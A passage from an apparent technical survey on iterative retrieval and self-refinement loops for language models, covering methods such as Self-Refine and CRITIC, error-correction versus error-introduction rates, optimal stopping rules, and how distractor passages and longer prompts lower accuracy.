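$$fb_t = M(p_{\text{fb}} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_t), \qquad y_{t+1} = M(p_{\text{refine}} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_0 \,\|\, fb_0 \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, y_t \,\|\, fb_t),$$

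where $p_{\text{fb}}$ and $p_{\text{refine}}$ are the prompts for criticising and rewriting. In one example, the first draft is a program that adds the numbers from 1 to $N$ one at a time. The feedback points out that this is slow and suggests the formula $N(N+1)/2$, and the next draft uses it.

In the rewriting step, the model reads only the task, the fixed prompts and text it wrote itself. Iter-RetGen instead uses its draft only to search, then answers from the newly retrieved passages.

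In the Lewiston Maineiacs example, a model criticising the first draft might notice that the seat count belonged to a different arena. It could then withdraw the number, but it would still need the second search to find the right one, unless it remembered it. Iter-RetGen, however, has no step for catching bad reasoning, so a model that misreads the right passages may misread them again.

Self-refinement therefore suits faults that are visible in the draft, such as a missed instruction, a clumsy sentence or slow code. Madaan and colleagues found large gains on such tasks. When GPT-4 had to write a sentence containing 20 to 30 given keywords, coverage rose from 15.0% to 45.0%. In blind comparisons of dialogue replies, its replies were preferred in 74.6% of cases, up from 25.4%. Specific feedback helped most. When asked to reverse the sentiment of a text, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback,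 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none.

Mathematics was the exception, with GPT-4 rising only from 92.9% to 93.1% and GPT-3.5 staying at 64.1%. The models couldn't tell which answers contained errors, and ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the problems was that everything looked good. When an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong, it could fix some of the errors, and the gain rose to more than five points.

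### Checking drafts with a search engine

*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) combines the two kinds of loop. The model first answers from memory, reasoning step by step. It then checks whether the answer is plausible and true, writes a Google query, and reads up to 400 characters from the top page. It can search several times before writing its criticism and a new answer. The loop allows up to three corrections and stops early if the answer stays the same for two corrections in a row.

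The model criticises its own draft, as in Self-Refine, and also uses newly retrieved text, as in Iter-RetGen. The retrieved text lets it add missing facts as well as correct faults visible in the draft.

Gou and colleagues also ran the same loop without the search engine, so the model had to make up its own evidence. This comparison is especially useful because the model, questions and prompts are otherwise the same. The scores below are exact match for ChatGPT on 500 questions from each dataset. AmbigNQ is a version of Natural Questions that accepts several answers when a question is ambiguous.

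| Method | AmbigNQ | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer, no search | 51.8 | 72.9 | 32.7 |
| CRITIC without search | 55.2 | 73.5 | 33.1 |
| CRITIC with search | 62.0 | 75.1 | 40.3 |
| ReAct | 52.0 | 63.7 | 39.1 |
| ReAct, then CRITIC | 60.4 | 75.5 | 37.9 |

On HotpotQA, self-criticism alone produced two more correct answers out of 500, while self-criticism with search produced 38 more. With the older text-davinci-003, self-criticism without search scored 2.2 points lower on AmbigNQ than the model's first answers.

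ReAct searches while it works out its answer. Without any checking stage, it scored nearly as well as CRITIC on HotpotQA, and checking its answers afterwards lowered the score slightly. Most of CRITIC's gain on HotpotQA therefore seems to come from having evidence, and whether the model searches before or after drafting seems to matter less. On the other two datasets, checking ReAct's answers helped a lot.

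Using an outside tool to check answers does not always improve them either. In *Instruct-of-Reflection*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran CRITIC for several rounds with GPT-3.5 on two sets of mathematics word problems, GSM8K and SVAMP. Accuracy was unstable and sometimes fell below that of the first answer, though it was steadier than with self-criticism alone. This conflicts with the gain of 5.7 points that Gou and colleagues had found on GSM8K with a similar model. For mathematics, CRITIC uses a code interpreter, which shows whether a program crashes and what number it prints, but not whether the program represents the problem correctly. A retrieved passage can contradict a factual answer much more directly.

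### When one more revision helps

Any revision corrects some wrong answers and spoils some right ones. Let $A$ be the share of answers that are right beforehand. The error correction rate (ECR) is the share of wrong answers that the revision makes right, and the error introduction rate (EIR) is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. The right answers afterwards are the ones that survived plus the ones that the revision corrected:

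$$A' = A(1 - \mathrm{EIR}) + (1 - A)\,\mathrm{ECR}.$$

Subtracting $A$ gives the change in accuracy,

$$A' - A = (1 - A)\,\mathrm{ECR} - A \cdot \mathrm{EIR},$$

which is positive only if

$$\frac{\mathrm{ECR}}{\mathrm{EIR}} > \frac{A}{1 - A}.$$

Suppose a revision step corrects 10% of wrong answers and spoils 2% of right ones, a ratio of 5. A model that starts at 80% accuracy needs a ratio above 4 to improve, so its accuracy rises to 80.4%. A model that starts at 90% needs a ratio above 9, so its accuracy falls to 89.2%. The stronger model does worse because it has fewer errors to correct and more right answers to lose.

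If both rates stayed constant, repeated revision would move accuracy towards $\mathrm{ECR}/(\mathrm{ECR}+\mathrm{EIR})$, which is 0.833 here, from any starting point. The rates probably change, since early rounds fix the easiest errors and leave the hard ones. The inequality also applies to a single answer, with $A$ as the probability that it is right. A system with a well-calibrated confidence score could therefore revise only the answers scoring below 0.833, if the two rates are about the same for confident and unconfident answers. Revision also takes time and computation, so it is a net loss if accuracy only stays the same.

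Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, derived this condition and tested it on seven models, using GSM8K, the harder mathematics set MATH, and StrategyQA. Revision avoided lowering accuracy only where the EIR was below about 0.5%. o3-mini gained 3.4 points, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6 and o4-mini broke even, while GPT-5 was among those that lost accuracy. The 0.5% boundary describes only these models and tests. At 95% accuracy, for example, revision with an EIR of 0.5% helps only if the ECR is above 9.5%.

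Liu and Meng also tested a prompt that told GPT-4o-mini to verify its answer before changing anything. It cut the model's EIR from 2% to 0% and turned a 6.2-point loss in accuracy into a gain of only 0.2 points. An EIR of 2% can lower accuracy by at most two points per round, so the original loss must have built up over several rounds. Liu and Meng suggest that raising the ECR probably takes training.

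### Gains that depended on the answer key

Early experiments reported large gains from self-correction on reasoning tasks. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, showed that some of these gains came from the stopping rule. The loops checked each draft against the correct answer and stopped as soon as it matched, so the model could not replace a right answer with a wrong one, and the EIR in the formula was necessarily zero.

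Huang and colleagues repeated the experiments with and without the answer key. Without it, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer, a setting they call intrinsic self-correction. CommonsenseQA is a multiple-choice test, and the model answered the HotpotQA questions from memory.

| Model | Condition | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | First answer | 75.9 | 75.8 | 26.0 |
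| GPT-3.5 | Revised, with answer key | 84.3 | 89.7 | 29.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | Revised twice, no key | 74.7 | 41.8 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4 | First answer | 95.5 | 82.0 | 49.0 |
| GPT-4 | Revised, with answer key | 97.5 | 85.5 | 59.0 |
| GPT-4 | Revised twice, no key | 89.0 | 80.0 | 43.0 |

Every gain became a loss, and although the HotpotQA figures cover only 100 questions, the other sets show the same pattern. GPT-3.5's sharp drop on CommonsenseQA is partly due to the format, because the wrong options are often plausible and asking the model to review its answer nudges it towards picking another. Rewording that request for GPT-4-Turbo reduced the losses but did not produce a gain.

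Huang and colleagues found two other problems with earlier comparisons, one of which was a weak first prompt. On the keyword task from *Self-Refine*, the feedback prompt described the requirements more fully than the original instruction. When they put those requirements into the first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

The other was unequal computation. Self-correction calls the model several times, so it is fairer to compare it with other methods that use as many calls. One such method is self-consistency, which samples several answers independently and takes the most common. On GSM8K, a single answer scored 76.7, a debate among copies of the model that used nine responses scored 83.0, and self-consistency with nine samples scored 88.2. Anyone who compares a revising loop only with a single answer will attribute to criticism gains that repeated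 sampling could have produced.

The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) similarly found no earlier work in which prompting a model for feedback on its own answers succeeded on general tasks. Self-correction did work with reliable external feedback, after large-scale training, or on tasks unusually well suited to it, such as those whose answers can be split into parts and checked separately.

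### Newer models and a wider range of tasks

Later studies report more mixed results. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark called CorrectBench and compared methods with and without outside tools, using roughly 100 questions from each of seven test sets. Averaged over several models, accuracy on HotpotQA was 80.8% for the first answer and 85.5% with Self-Refine. It was also 85.5% with RARR, which looks up evidence and edits the answer to fit. Simply asking for step-by-step reasoning gave 83.3%. Tools made much more difference to Reflexion, another revision method, which scored 69.5% without them and 88.0% with them.

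The largest gain was on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, where Self-Refine raised accuracy from 18.6% to 40.7%. The baseline is suspiciously low, since GPQA questions normally have four options and guessing would score about 25%. Some of the improvement may come from a poor first prompt or from first answers in an unusable format, similar to the weak-prompt problem that Huang and colleagues described.

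Tie and colleagues also measured correction and error rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with two methods. Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) has the model write and answer questions that test its own draft, without tools, while RARR uses outside evidence. The accuracies after revision in the table below come from putting those rates and Claude's accuracy on its first answers into the formula above. They are rough because the answers used to measure the rates came from several models. All figures are percentages.

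| Test set | First answer | CoVe, ECR and EIR | After CoVe | RARR, ECR and EIR | After RARR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 32.3 | 31.6 and 8.1 | 51.1 | 30.7 and 5.5 | 51.3 |
| AQUA (mathematics) | 81.3 | 36.0 and 8.0 | 81.5 | 49.3 and 4.3 | 87.0 |
| HotpotQA | 88.3 | 52.1 and 6.7 | 88.5 | 51.3 and 4.5 | 90.3 |

On HotpotQA, the two methods correct about the same share of errors, but RARR turns fewer right answers into wrong ones. At 88% accuracy, RARR therefore gains two points, while the other method gains almost nothing. On GPQA, this advantage hardly matters because most first answers are wrong.

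Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, looked for tasks where self-criticism should work. They tested five models on tasks including Boolean satisfiability (SAT), which asks for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. Such values are hard to find but easy to check. Self-correction improved every model's score, raising Claude Haiku 4.5 from 75.6% to 93.6% and Mistral Large from 34.6% to 65.0%.

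Results were more mixed on BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which tests expert knowledge. Stav and colleagues report how many answers changed in each direction, so the rates can be calculated.

| Model and test | First answer | ECR | EIR | Ratio | Ratio needed | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% | 74% | 0% | no errors introduced | 3.1 | 93.6% |
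| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0% | 20% | 38% | 0.52 | 0.54 | 34.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, HLE | 11.0% | 12% | 77% | 0.16 | 0.12 | 13.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, BBEH open answers | 80.9% | 9% | 0.5% | 19 | 4.2 | 82.3% |

The HLE row shows that accuracy alone can be misleading. Claude Haiku abandoned about three quarters of its correct answers, yet its accuracy rose because it had few correct answers to begin with. This looks more like guessing again than finding mistakes, and the gain wasn't statistically significant. Stav and colleagues didn't compare self-correction with sampling several answers, so some of the gains in other rows may also come from the extra attempt.

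Within BBEH, self-correction helped more on tasks whose answers were easier to verify, with a rank correlation of 0.65. Two language models rated how verifiable each task was, so the figure is only indicative, but it fits the SAT results. This pattern also explains why multi-hop questions are poorly suited to self-criticism, since a model usually can't check an answer such as who built a roller coaster without looking it up or already knowing it.

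*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models fail at finding faults or at fixing them. It gave 34 models 1,000 problems in subjects including law, mathematics and the humanities. Each problem had a checklist averaging about ten items, and an answer passed only if it satisfied them all. Each model had up to five turns, including its first answer.

When the models had to find their own faults, their scores changed little between the first and fifth turns, from a loss of 2.5 points to a gain of 2.6. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored highest, rose from 29.5% to 31.3%. When Lee and colleagues told the models which items they had failed, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 94.7% and Claude Opus 4.1 rose from 18.7% to 98.4%. Showing Gemini the whole checklist without marking the failed items brought it to 75.8%.

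Ordinary feedback would help less than these gains suggest, because most checklists were written from a reference answer and may reveal parts of it. The failure without feedback still matches earlier work, cited in *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), which found that models can repair an error when told where it is but can't locate it themselves.

There is only weak evidence that a search loop helps a model revise by letting it check its draft against the passages already in the prompt. In *FinLFQA*, Long, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave eight models extracts from company reports and asked for long answers with supporting evidence and calculations. Without external feedback, rereading and revising brought limited gains, though it made the models' code run more reliably.

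### How refinement loops stop

Most refinement loops stop after a fixed number of rounds. Self-Refine allows up to four, and most of the benefit comes early. Scores for code optimisation rose from 22.0 to 27.0 after one revision, then to 27.9 and 28.8 after the next two. In acronym generation, however, a revision could improve one quality and worsen another, so Madaan and colleagues had the model score its drafts and used the scores to choose among them.

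Letting the model decide when it has finished is unreliable. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, models typically stopped at the third or fourth turn, when most answers still failed the checklist, and models that continued longer tended to score lower. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning became 69.7% shorter after the first turn, and in later turns it mostly confirmed that its existing answer was consistent.

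Liu and colleagues tried a rule based on whether the answer changes. After each revision, the system compares the old answer with the new one. If they differ, the model picks the better one and continues from it. If they agree and the model judges them sound, the loop stops. If they agree but the model judges them wrong, it starts a new answer instead of revising the old one. This avoids extra rounds on settled answers and lets the model start over when revision is stuck, but the decisions to stop and to start over still rely on the model judging its own answers.

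#### An optimal threshold

Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, worked out the best rule for a case where the system can measure quality. After each draft, an outside test gives a score $x$ between 0 and 1. Stopping earns $\beta x$, where $\beta$ is the value of a perfect output, and each further revision costs $c$. With at most $N$ revisions, the value of being at score $x$ after $k$ of them is

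$$V_k(x) = \max\big\{\beta x,\; -c + \mathbb{E}[V_{k+1}(x')]\big\},$$

where $x'$ is the score after the next revision. The first term is the value of stopping and the second the value of continuing.

They proved that a single threshold $\alpha$ is then optimal in every round. The system stops once the score reaches $\alpha$ and otherwise continues until it runs out of rounds. At or above the threshold, the expected gain from one more revision is worth no more than it costs:

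$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}[x' - x] \le c.$$

Each round of revision with Claude Haiku 4.5 cost about one cent. If a perfect program is worth a dollar, another round is worthwhile only if the expected gain in score is more than 0.01.

Looking one step ahead is enough under the proof's assumptions. The system keeps its best draft, so the score never falls. The expected gain from a revision depends only on the current score and shrinks as that score rises, while the cost per round stays constant. Therefore, once a revision isn't worth its cost, no later one will be.

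Hammar and colleagues tested the rule on programming tasks, where the score combined passing the tests with speed and memory use. They fitted it on 50 tasks and evaluated it on 50 others, with three models and four values of $\beta$. In all twelve combinations of model and $\beta$, the score minus cost was higher with the rule than with any fixed count from one to six rounds.

The most important assumption, that a test suite can score each answer, doesn't hold for question answering. A live system has no such tests, so it can't identify the best draft and may replace a good one with a worse one. Even for code, the rule is flawed because it uses only the current score. It treats a task that has failed eight times the same as one that has failed once, and keeps revising until it reaches the cap.

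#### Stopping when the meaning settles

Semantic early stopping needs no quality score. Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, had one model write an answer and another criticise it, for up to six rounds. An embedding model turns each draft into a vector $e_t$, and the distance between consecutive drafts is

$$d_t = 1 - \cos(e_t, e_{t-1}).$$

The loop stops when $d_t$ stays below 0.06 for two consecutive rounds. On the question "Are both Cypress and Ajuga genera?", whose answer is no, the distances were 0.144, 0.027 and 0.007, so the loop stopped at the fourth draft. By then the answer had grown from 16 words to 162.

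Shrivastava tested the rule on 60 HotpotQA questions with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Each question came with about four passages, including the ones needed to answer it, and the loop never searched for more. The quality score, from 0 to 1, came from the same Llama model acting as a judge.

| Rule | Average rounds | Tokens used, against six rounds | Quality, against six rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
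| Always six rounds | 6.0 | | |
| Stop when the meaning settles | 3.9 | 38% fewer | −0.004 |
| Always one round | 1.0 | 86% fewer | +0.030 |
| Also stop when the judged quality stops rising | 2.4 | 129% more | −0.004 |
| Oracle (best-scoring round) | 2.7 | 170% more | +0.115 |

Semantic stopping saved more than a third of the tokens with no detectable loss of quality. But keeping the first draft used even fewer tokens and scored at least as well, so not revising was the better choice on these questions. Consulting the judge after every round used more tokens than the skipped rounds saved. Letting the critic decide when to stop saved no tokens, because the loop still averaged six rounds.

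The oracle's lead suggests that many trajectories contained a better draft than the one returned. Some of that lead is due to noise, because picking the highest of several noisy scores favors drafts that scored well by luck. Part of it may be real, but the distance between drafts can't be used to identify the best one. It measures only whether the answer is still changing, and a model can settle on a wrong answer as easily as a right one.

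### Comparing the two at equal cost

None of these studies compares Iter-RetGen with Self-Refine on the same questions using equal resources. The closest is Gou and colleagues' test of CRITIC with and without search. Search added 7.2 points on HotpotQA, but that version used more resources because it ran queries and read more text. Because the model wrote its first answer from memory, the test measures the value of having some evidence, while someone building a search loop usually wants to know whether a second search helps more than a round of self-criticism.

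Tie and colleagues reported token use and model calls for 150 problems from MATH. Without tools, Reflexion used 1,460 tokens and 3.5 model calls per problem and reached 72.8% accuracy. With tools, it used 1,712 tokens and 4 calls and reached 74.5%, a difference of two or three problems. The two versions used close to the same amount of computation, but mathematics problems seldom depend on a missing fact, so their similar accuracy may not carry over to multi-hop questions.

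A direct test would give every method the same first draft, retrieved passages, and budget. One method would use the budget to search again, another to criticize its own draft, and a third to sample more answers and take the most common. Until someone runs this test, the case for searching again on multi-hop questions rests mainly on the CRITIC comparison and on the fact that rereading a draft can't supply information missing from both the model and its passages.

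## When another search is worth its cost

A loop should search again only if the expected improvement in its answer is worth more than the cost of the searches needed to achieve it. To compare the two, the designer has to express both in the same unit. Let $W(s_t)$ be the expected score if the model answers in state $s_t$, such as the probability that the answer is right, and let $c$ be the cost of one more search. If a right answer is worth a dollar and a search costs five cents in fees, computation and waiting, then $c = 0.05$.

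### Working backwards from the last round

In the last permitted round, $T$, the system has no choice left, so the value of being there is simply $V_T(s_T) = W(s_T)$. One round earlier, it can answer or pay $c$ for the final search, and the value of that state is the better of the two. This value then feeds into the choice one round before that, and so on back to the start:

$$V_t(s_t) = \max\big\{W(s_t),\; \mathbb{E}[V_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t] - c\big\}.$$

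The expectation averages over what the next search might return. The system should stop when the first term is at least as large as the second, which is the value of continuing. The second term uses $V_{t+1}$, which already includes the option to stop or search again later. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) points out that comparing the present with only the next state is therefore not shortsighted.

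Hammar and colleagues' threshold for revising programs comes from the same kind of recursion, but they could score each draft with a test suite, whereas a search loop has to estimate both terms. Park and colleagues' Stop-RAG is a judge that learns to estimate them from past trajectories.

In an invented example, a model has a budget of three searches, at $c = 0.05$ each, to answer a two-hop question. It has a 0.20 chance of answering correctly from memory. The first search finds an article that names the company but not its country, which barely helps. The second uses the company's name to find the country. The third returns only distractors.

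| Searches made | Accuracy if it answers now | Accuracy minus total cost | Value of the best plan from here | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | Search |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.65 | Search |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 | Answer |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.68 | Answer |

The fourth column is calculated from the bottom row upwards, leaving out the cost of searches already made. After two searches, a third would be worth 0.68 − 0.05 = 0.63, less than the 0.70 from answering immediately, so the system should answer. After one search, continuing is worth 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65, far more than the 0.22 from answering. At the start, continuing is worth 0.65 − 0.05 = 0.60. The best plan is therefore to search twice and then answer.

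### Why looking one search ahead can fail

A simpler rule compares answering now with searching exactly once more and then answering. It continues only if

$$\mathbb{E}[W(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t] - W(s_t) > c.$$

In the example, the first search adds 0.02 and costs 0.05, so a model following this one-step rule answers from memory and earns 0.20, a third of what the best plan earns. The model would start searching only if a search cost less than 0.02, even though the two-search plan beats answering at once for any cost below 0.25. Exactly one search is never the best choice, whatever the cost, because the first search is useful only for making the second one possible.

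The textbook chapter *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* explains that the one-step rule can stop too soon but is always right to continue, because it continues only when searching once more and then stopping does at least as well as stopping now. A designer can therefore follow the rule until it would stop, and only then look further ahead. One check from the same chapter, which needs little computation, compares stopping with committing to two, three or more further searches. This check finds the two-search plan in the example, but it can still stop too soon in other cases because a fixed commitment leaves out the chance to react to what each search returns.

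Salla and Stepputtis (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, prove that the one-step rule is correct when each step adds no more than the one before. They study how long a control system should compute before acting, but the argument also applies to a search loop whose accuracy after each search is fixed in advance. Hammar and colleagues' threshold relied on similarly shrinking gains. When results are random, the rule is correct if, whenever it stops in one state, it would also stop in every state that could follow. Such problems are called monotone, a notion from Chow and Robbins (1961). The proof works backwards. Before the last round, only one step remains, so if the rule stops there, stopping is correct and the state's value is the value of answering. If the rule stops one round earlier, it would also stop in every state that could follow, so its comparison already uses the correct values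 for those states. The same argument applies to each earlier round.

Multi-hop questions violate this condition. In the example, the gains are 0.02, 0.48 and −0.02. The second is the largest because the first search finds only a name, not the answer. Forcing every loop to search at least once would fix this example, but a three-hop question can have two searches in a row that hardly change the answer.

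Average results can hide the problem. *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?* (2026) had the search agent Search-R1 answer each of 200 questions after a fixed number of searches, and measured exact match. The last row of the table below subtracts an assumed penalty of five points per search.

| Searches | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 18.5 | 34.0 | 43.0 | 46.0 | 47.0 |
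| Minus 5 points per search | 18.5 | 29.0 | 33.0 | 31.0 | 27.0 |

The gains shrink (15.5, 9, 3 and 1), so with this penalty per search, a one-step rule applied to the averages would correctly choose two searches for every question. But a smooth average doesn't mean that each question improves smoothly. Suppose 60% of questions go from 0.20 to 0.70 after one search, and the other 40% stay at 0.20 until the second search takes them to 0.70. The average still shows diminishing gains, rising from 0.20 to 0.50 and then to 0.70, but a one-step rule that could tell the two groups apart would not search at all for the 40%.

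Varying the number of searches by question is still worthwhile if the stopping rule can predict far enough ahead. An example from Salla and Stepputtis, restated in terms of search, has three questions that need only one search and a fourth whose score rises by a quarter with each of four searches. Giving each easy question one search and the hard one four averages 1.75 searches per question and earns a perfect score. A schedule that ignores the question earns an average score of 0.86 with the same number of searches. The perfect score depends on identifying the hard question in advance, and their learned rule gained much less. On twelve tasks, mostly in control and robotics, it beat the best fixed amount of computation on seven and lost on four.

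### Classical search theory

Economics and ecology offer simple stopping rules, but the assumptions behind them don't hold for a language model's search. In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, Weitzman (1979) describes Pandora choosing among closed boxes. Opening a box costs $c$ and reveals a reward $x$, and when she stops, she keeps only the best reward she has found. If rewards arrive without delay, each box has a reservation price $z$ that solves $c = \mathbb{E}[\max(x - z, 0)]$. Pandora should open the box with the highest $z$ first, and stop once her best reward exceeds the $z$ of every closed box. This rule is optimal even though it evaluates each box separately, because the boxes are independent, she knows their odds, and she can go back to any earlier reward. In a multi-hop loop, one result determines what the next query can be, two passages may be decisive together even though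 neither is useful alone, and the system can't tell which of its drafts is right. Weitzman warned that the best strategy could become very complicated when rewards are related. Pirolli and Card (1995), in *Information Foraging in Information Access Environments*, applied the rule from ecology to people browsing documents. Under this rule, an animal feeding in a patch should leave when its rate of gain there falls to its long-run average over all patches, including the time spent travelling between them. This fits a service that could use the same computation for other users' questions, since the gain it forgoes there is part of $c$. But the rule depends on gains within a patch eventually diminishing. It also depends on an assumption that Stephens (1988) lists in *Foraging Theory Up, Down, and Sideways*, that the forager is completely informed and makes no use of what it learns while foraging,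 whereas a search agent writes its next query from what it has just read.

### Three reasons to stop searching

People often say a loop should stop when further retrieval is "no longer useful", which can describe three different situations. A system that can't distinguish them will sometimes stop at the right time but still return the wrong output.

One reason to stop searching and answer is that the evidence is sufficient, meaning that the passages support every fact the question requires. For the Lost Gravity question, the system needs both the article that names Mack Rides and the one that places the company in Germany. *HALT* (Roh and Han, 2026) bases its stopping rule on this coverage instead of on the model's confidence. A model can be confident with only one of the two articles, or unsure with both.

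Another reason to stop is that the source contains no more useful information. If the collection has no article about Mack Rides, accuracy stays low however many searches the loop runs. Reworded queries keep returning passages the system has already read, or new ones that add no needed fact. A badly written query produces the same results, so it makes sense to try at least one quite different query before giving up.

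When the source is exhausted, the right output may be "I don't know". Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs $L$, and declining to answer is worth 0. With probability $A$ of being right, answering is worth $A - (1 - A)L$, so the system should answer only if

$$A > \frac{L}{1 + L}.$$

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the system should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm, that threshold rises to 80%. Exact match scores both a wrong answer and "I don't know" as zero, so tuning a stopping rule on that score doesn't reward declining to answer.

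In the third situation, more text would do harm. The model may already have enough evidence, but the next passages could lead it away from that evidence. Measuring coverage won't detect this, because the needed facts are still in the prompt. A better warning is a new passage that contradicts earlier evidence, or an answer that changes after a search without any support for the change. A change on its own may just be a correction. Stopping prevents further harm, but to undo the harm from passages already in the prompt, the system has to remove them or go back to an earlier draft.

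A single confidence score can be low because a needed fact hasn't been retrieved yet, because the collection doesn't contain it, or because distractors surround it. The score doesn't distinguish these cases, and another search is likely to help only in the first. Park and colleagues point out that a judge trained only to predict whether the current answer is good may give a low score to a state that contains all the evidence but also a lot of noise. The low score then triggers another search, which adds more noise.

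### How much distractors and longer prompts cost

A single bad document can greatly lower a model's score. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested models on eleven benchmarks, adding either a random document or a hard distractor. A language model wrote the hard distractors to resemble the question without helping to answer it. These are some of the models' scores on MuSiQue.

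| Model | No distractor | Random document | Hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.3 | 85.0 | 37.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0 | 73.7 | 45.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.0 | 69.0 | 67.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.0 | 74.0 | 64.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 75.0 | 64.0 | 22.2 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score without distractors. The random document barely changed its score, but the hard distractor lowered it by 50 points. DeepSeek-R1's score fell about as much with either. A designer therefore can't predict a model's resistance to distractors from its accuracy without them. All of these models date from 2025, and newer ones may resist distractors better. The distractors were also made for the test, so most passages from an ordinary retriever are probably less distracting.

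*Sieve and Sage* (2026) changed one document in a set that had contained the answer. On MedQA, a set of medical questions, accuracy fell from 35.1% to 22.8% when the altered document conflicted with the evidence. But *MUDDLE* (2026) cites earlier findings that the damage from noise depends on how the noisy text relates to the question, and that some off-topic documents can help.

The first few distractors cause much of the loss in accuracy. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) hid one passage containing the answer among up to 128,000 tokens of other text. They varied the share $p$ of that text that was hard distractors, here Wikipedia passages that BM25 had retrieved for the question but that didn't contain the answer. The rest was filler or random passages. For one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on Natural Questions, raising $p$ from 0 to 10% caused 58% of the accuracy loss that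 came from raising it from 0 to 100%.

Gao and colleagues explain this through attention, the mechanism by which a language model weights the parts of its prompt. The weights add up to one, so passages compete for them. In simplified form, the share that goes to the needed passage is

$$\alpha(p) = \frac{1}{1 + (1-p)\,a + p\,b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ measure how much attention the distractors would attract if all of them were weak or all of them were hard. Since $b$ is much larger than $a$, even a small $p$ makes the denominator large. With 100 distractors, making ten of them hard cuts attention on the needed passage by 76%.

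In a search loop, nearly every retrieved passage resembles the question, so $p$ is close to 1 from the start. The formula then implies that each new batch of distractors lowers $\alpha$ further, because $b$ grows with the amount of text, but by less than the batch before. It also implies that removing half of the distractors recovers little of the loss. Consistent with this, Gao and colleagues found that filtering helped mainly by shortening the prompt, and that removing hard distractors helped substantially only when almost none remained.

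A longer input can by itself make a model perform worse. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on mathematics, question answering and coding. Performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew, even though the models could retrieve all the relevant information and the inputs were well within their officially supported lengths. The drop was similar when the evidence came immediately before the question. Asking the model to recite the evidence before solving the problem reduced the loss.

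A loop can also check passages before adding them to the prompt, which makes another search less risky. In *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a model assessed each passage. When the distractors came from other questions, this raised the share of real evidence among the selected documents from under half to about three quarters. Passages that asserted a plausible wrong answer were harder to separate from the evidence, but assessment still improved the answers.

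In ordinary loops, the harm seems much smaller than in these constructed tests. On 10 of the 200 questions given to Search-R1, the agent searched past a correct answer and ended with a wrong one. On another 60, it kept searching after reaching a correct answer but still ended with a correct one. Average exact match was still rising slightly at the fourth search. Over-search also mostly wasted tokens in Astaraki and colleagues' chemistry experiment. So for a typical question, the tokens a search uses matter more than the risk of distraction, but that risk grows if the collection contains confident, false statements.

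Distractors can also lead a model to search more or stop sooner. When Lee, Jo and colleagues gave models tools such as a retriever, the agents did better than models without tools on clean inputs but worse on noisy ones, partly because noise led them to keep calling the tools and collect more irrelevant text. A false document that states an answer outright can instead lead a model to search less. *DRNoise* (2026) set 100 research tasks in which the true answer had to be pieced together from several records, then added one ordinary-looking document that stated a different answer. Accuracy fell by 66 to 88 points in the four models that had done well without it. GPT-5.4's average number of searches dropped from 7.1 to 4.5, and the share of tasks on which it found a complete set of supporting records fell from 45% to 16%.

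*DRNoise* includes a simple model of this failure. Suppose an agent has to get through $m$ stages of searching to refute the false claim, and at each stage it stops with probability $s$. If every search it does make advances it one stage, it accepts the claim with probability

$$1 - (1 - s)^m.$$

If an agent has a 20% chance of stopping at each of three stages, it has a 49% chance of stopping at one of them, and a larger search budget doesn't help once it has stopped. GPT-5.4 answered 91 of the 100 tasks correctly when it received all the records directly along with the false document, but only 12 when it had to search for the records. Most of the failures when it had to search therefore came from searching too little after it had found a document that seemed to settle the question. A general instruction to verify the evidence raised the number of correct answers from 12 to 28.

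## Stopping rules that need no trained judge

A running system can't calculate how much its next search would help, so the simplest stopping rules use something easier to measure, such as the number of rounds so far, the model's rating of its own confidence, the probabilities of the words it wrote, or whether its answer has changed. None of these requires training a separate model, though some need a small set of questions with known answers to set a threshold.

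### A fixed number of rounds

A fixed budget requires setting only the number of rounds. To choose it, a designer can run the loop to its cap on a few hundred questions with known answers, score the draft after every round, and find the point where the average gain no longer justifies another round.

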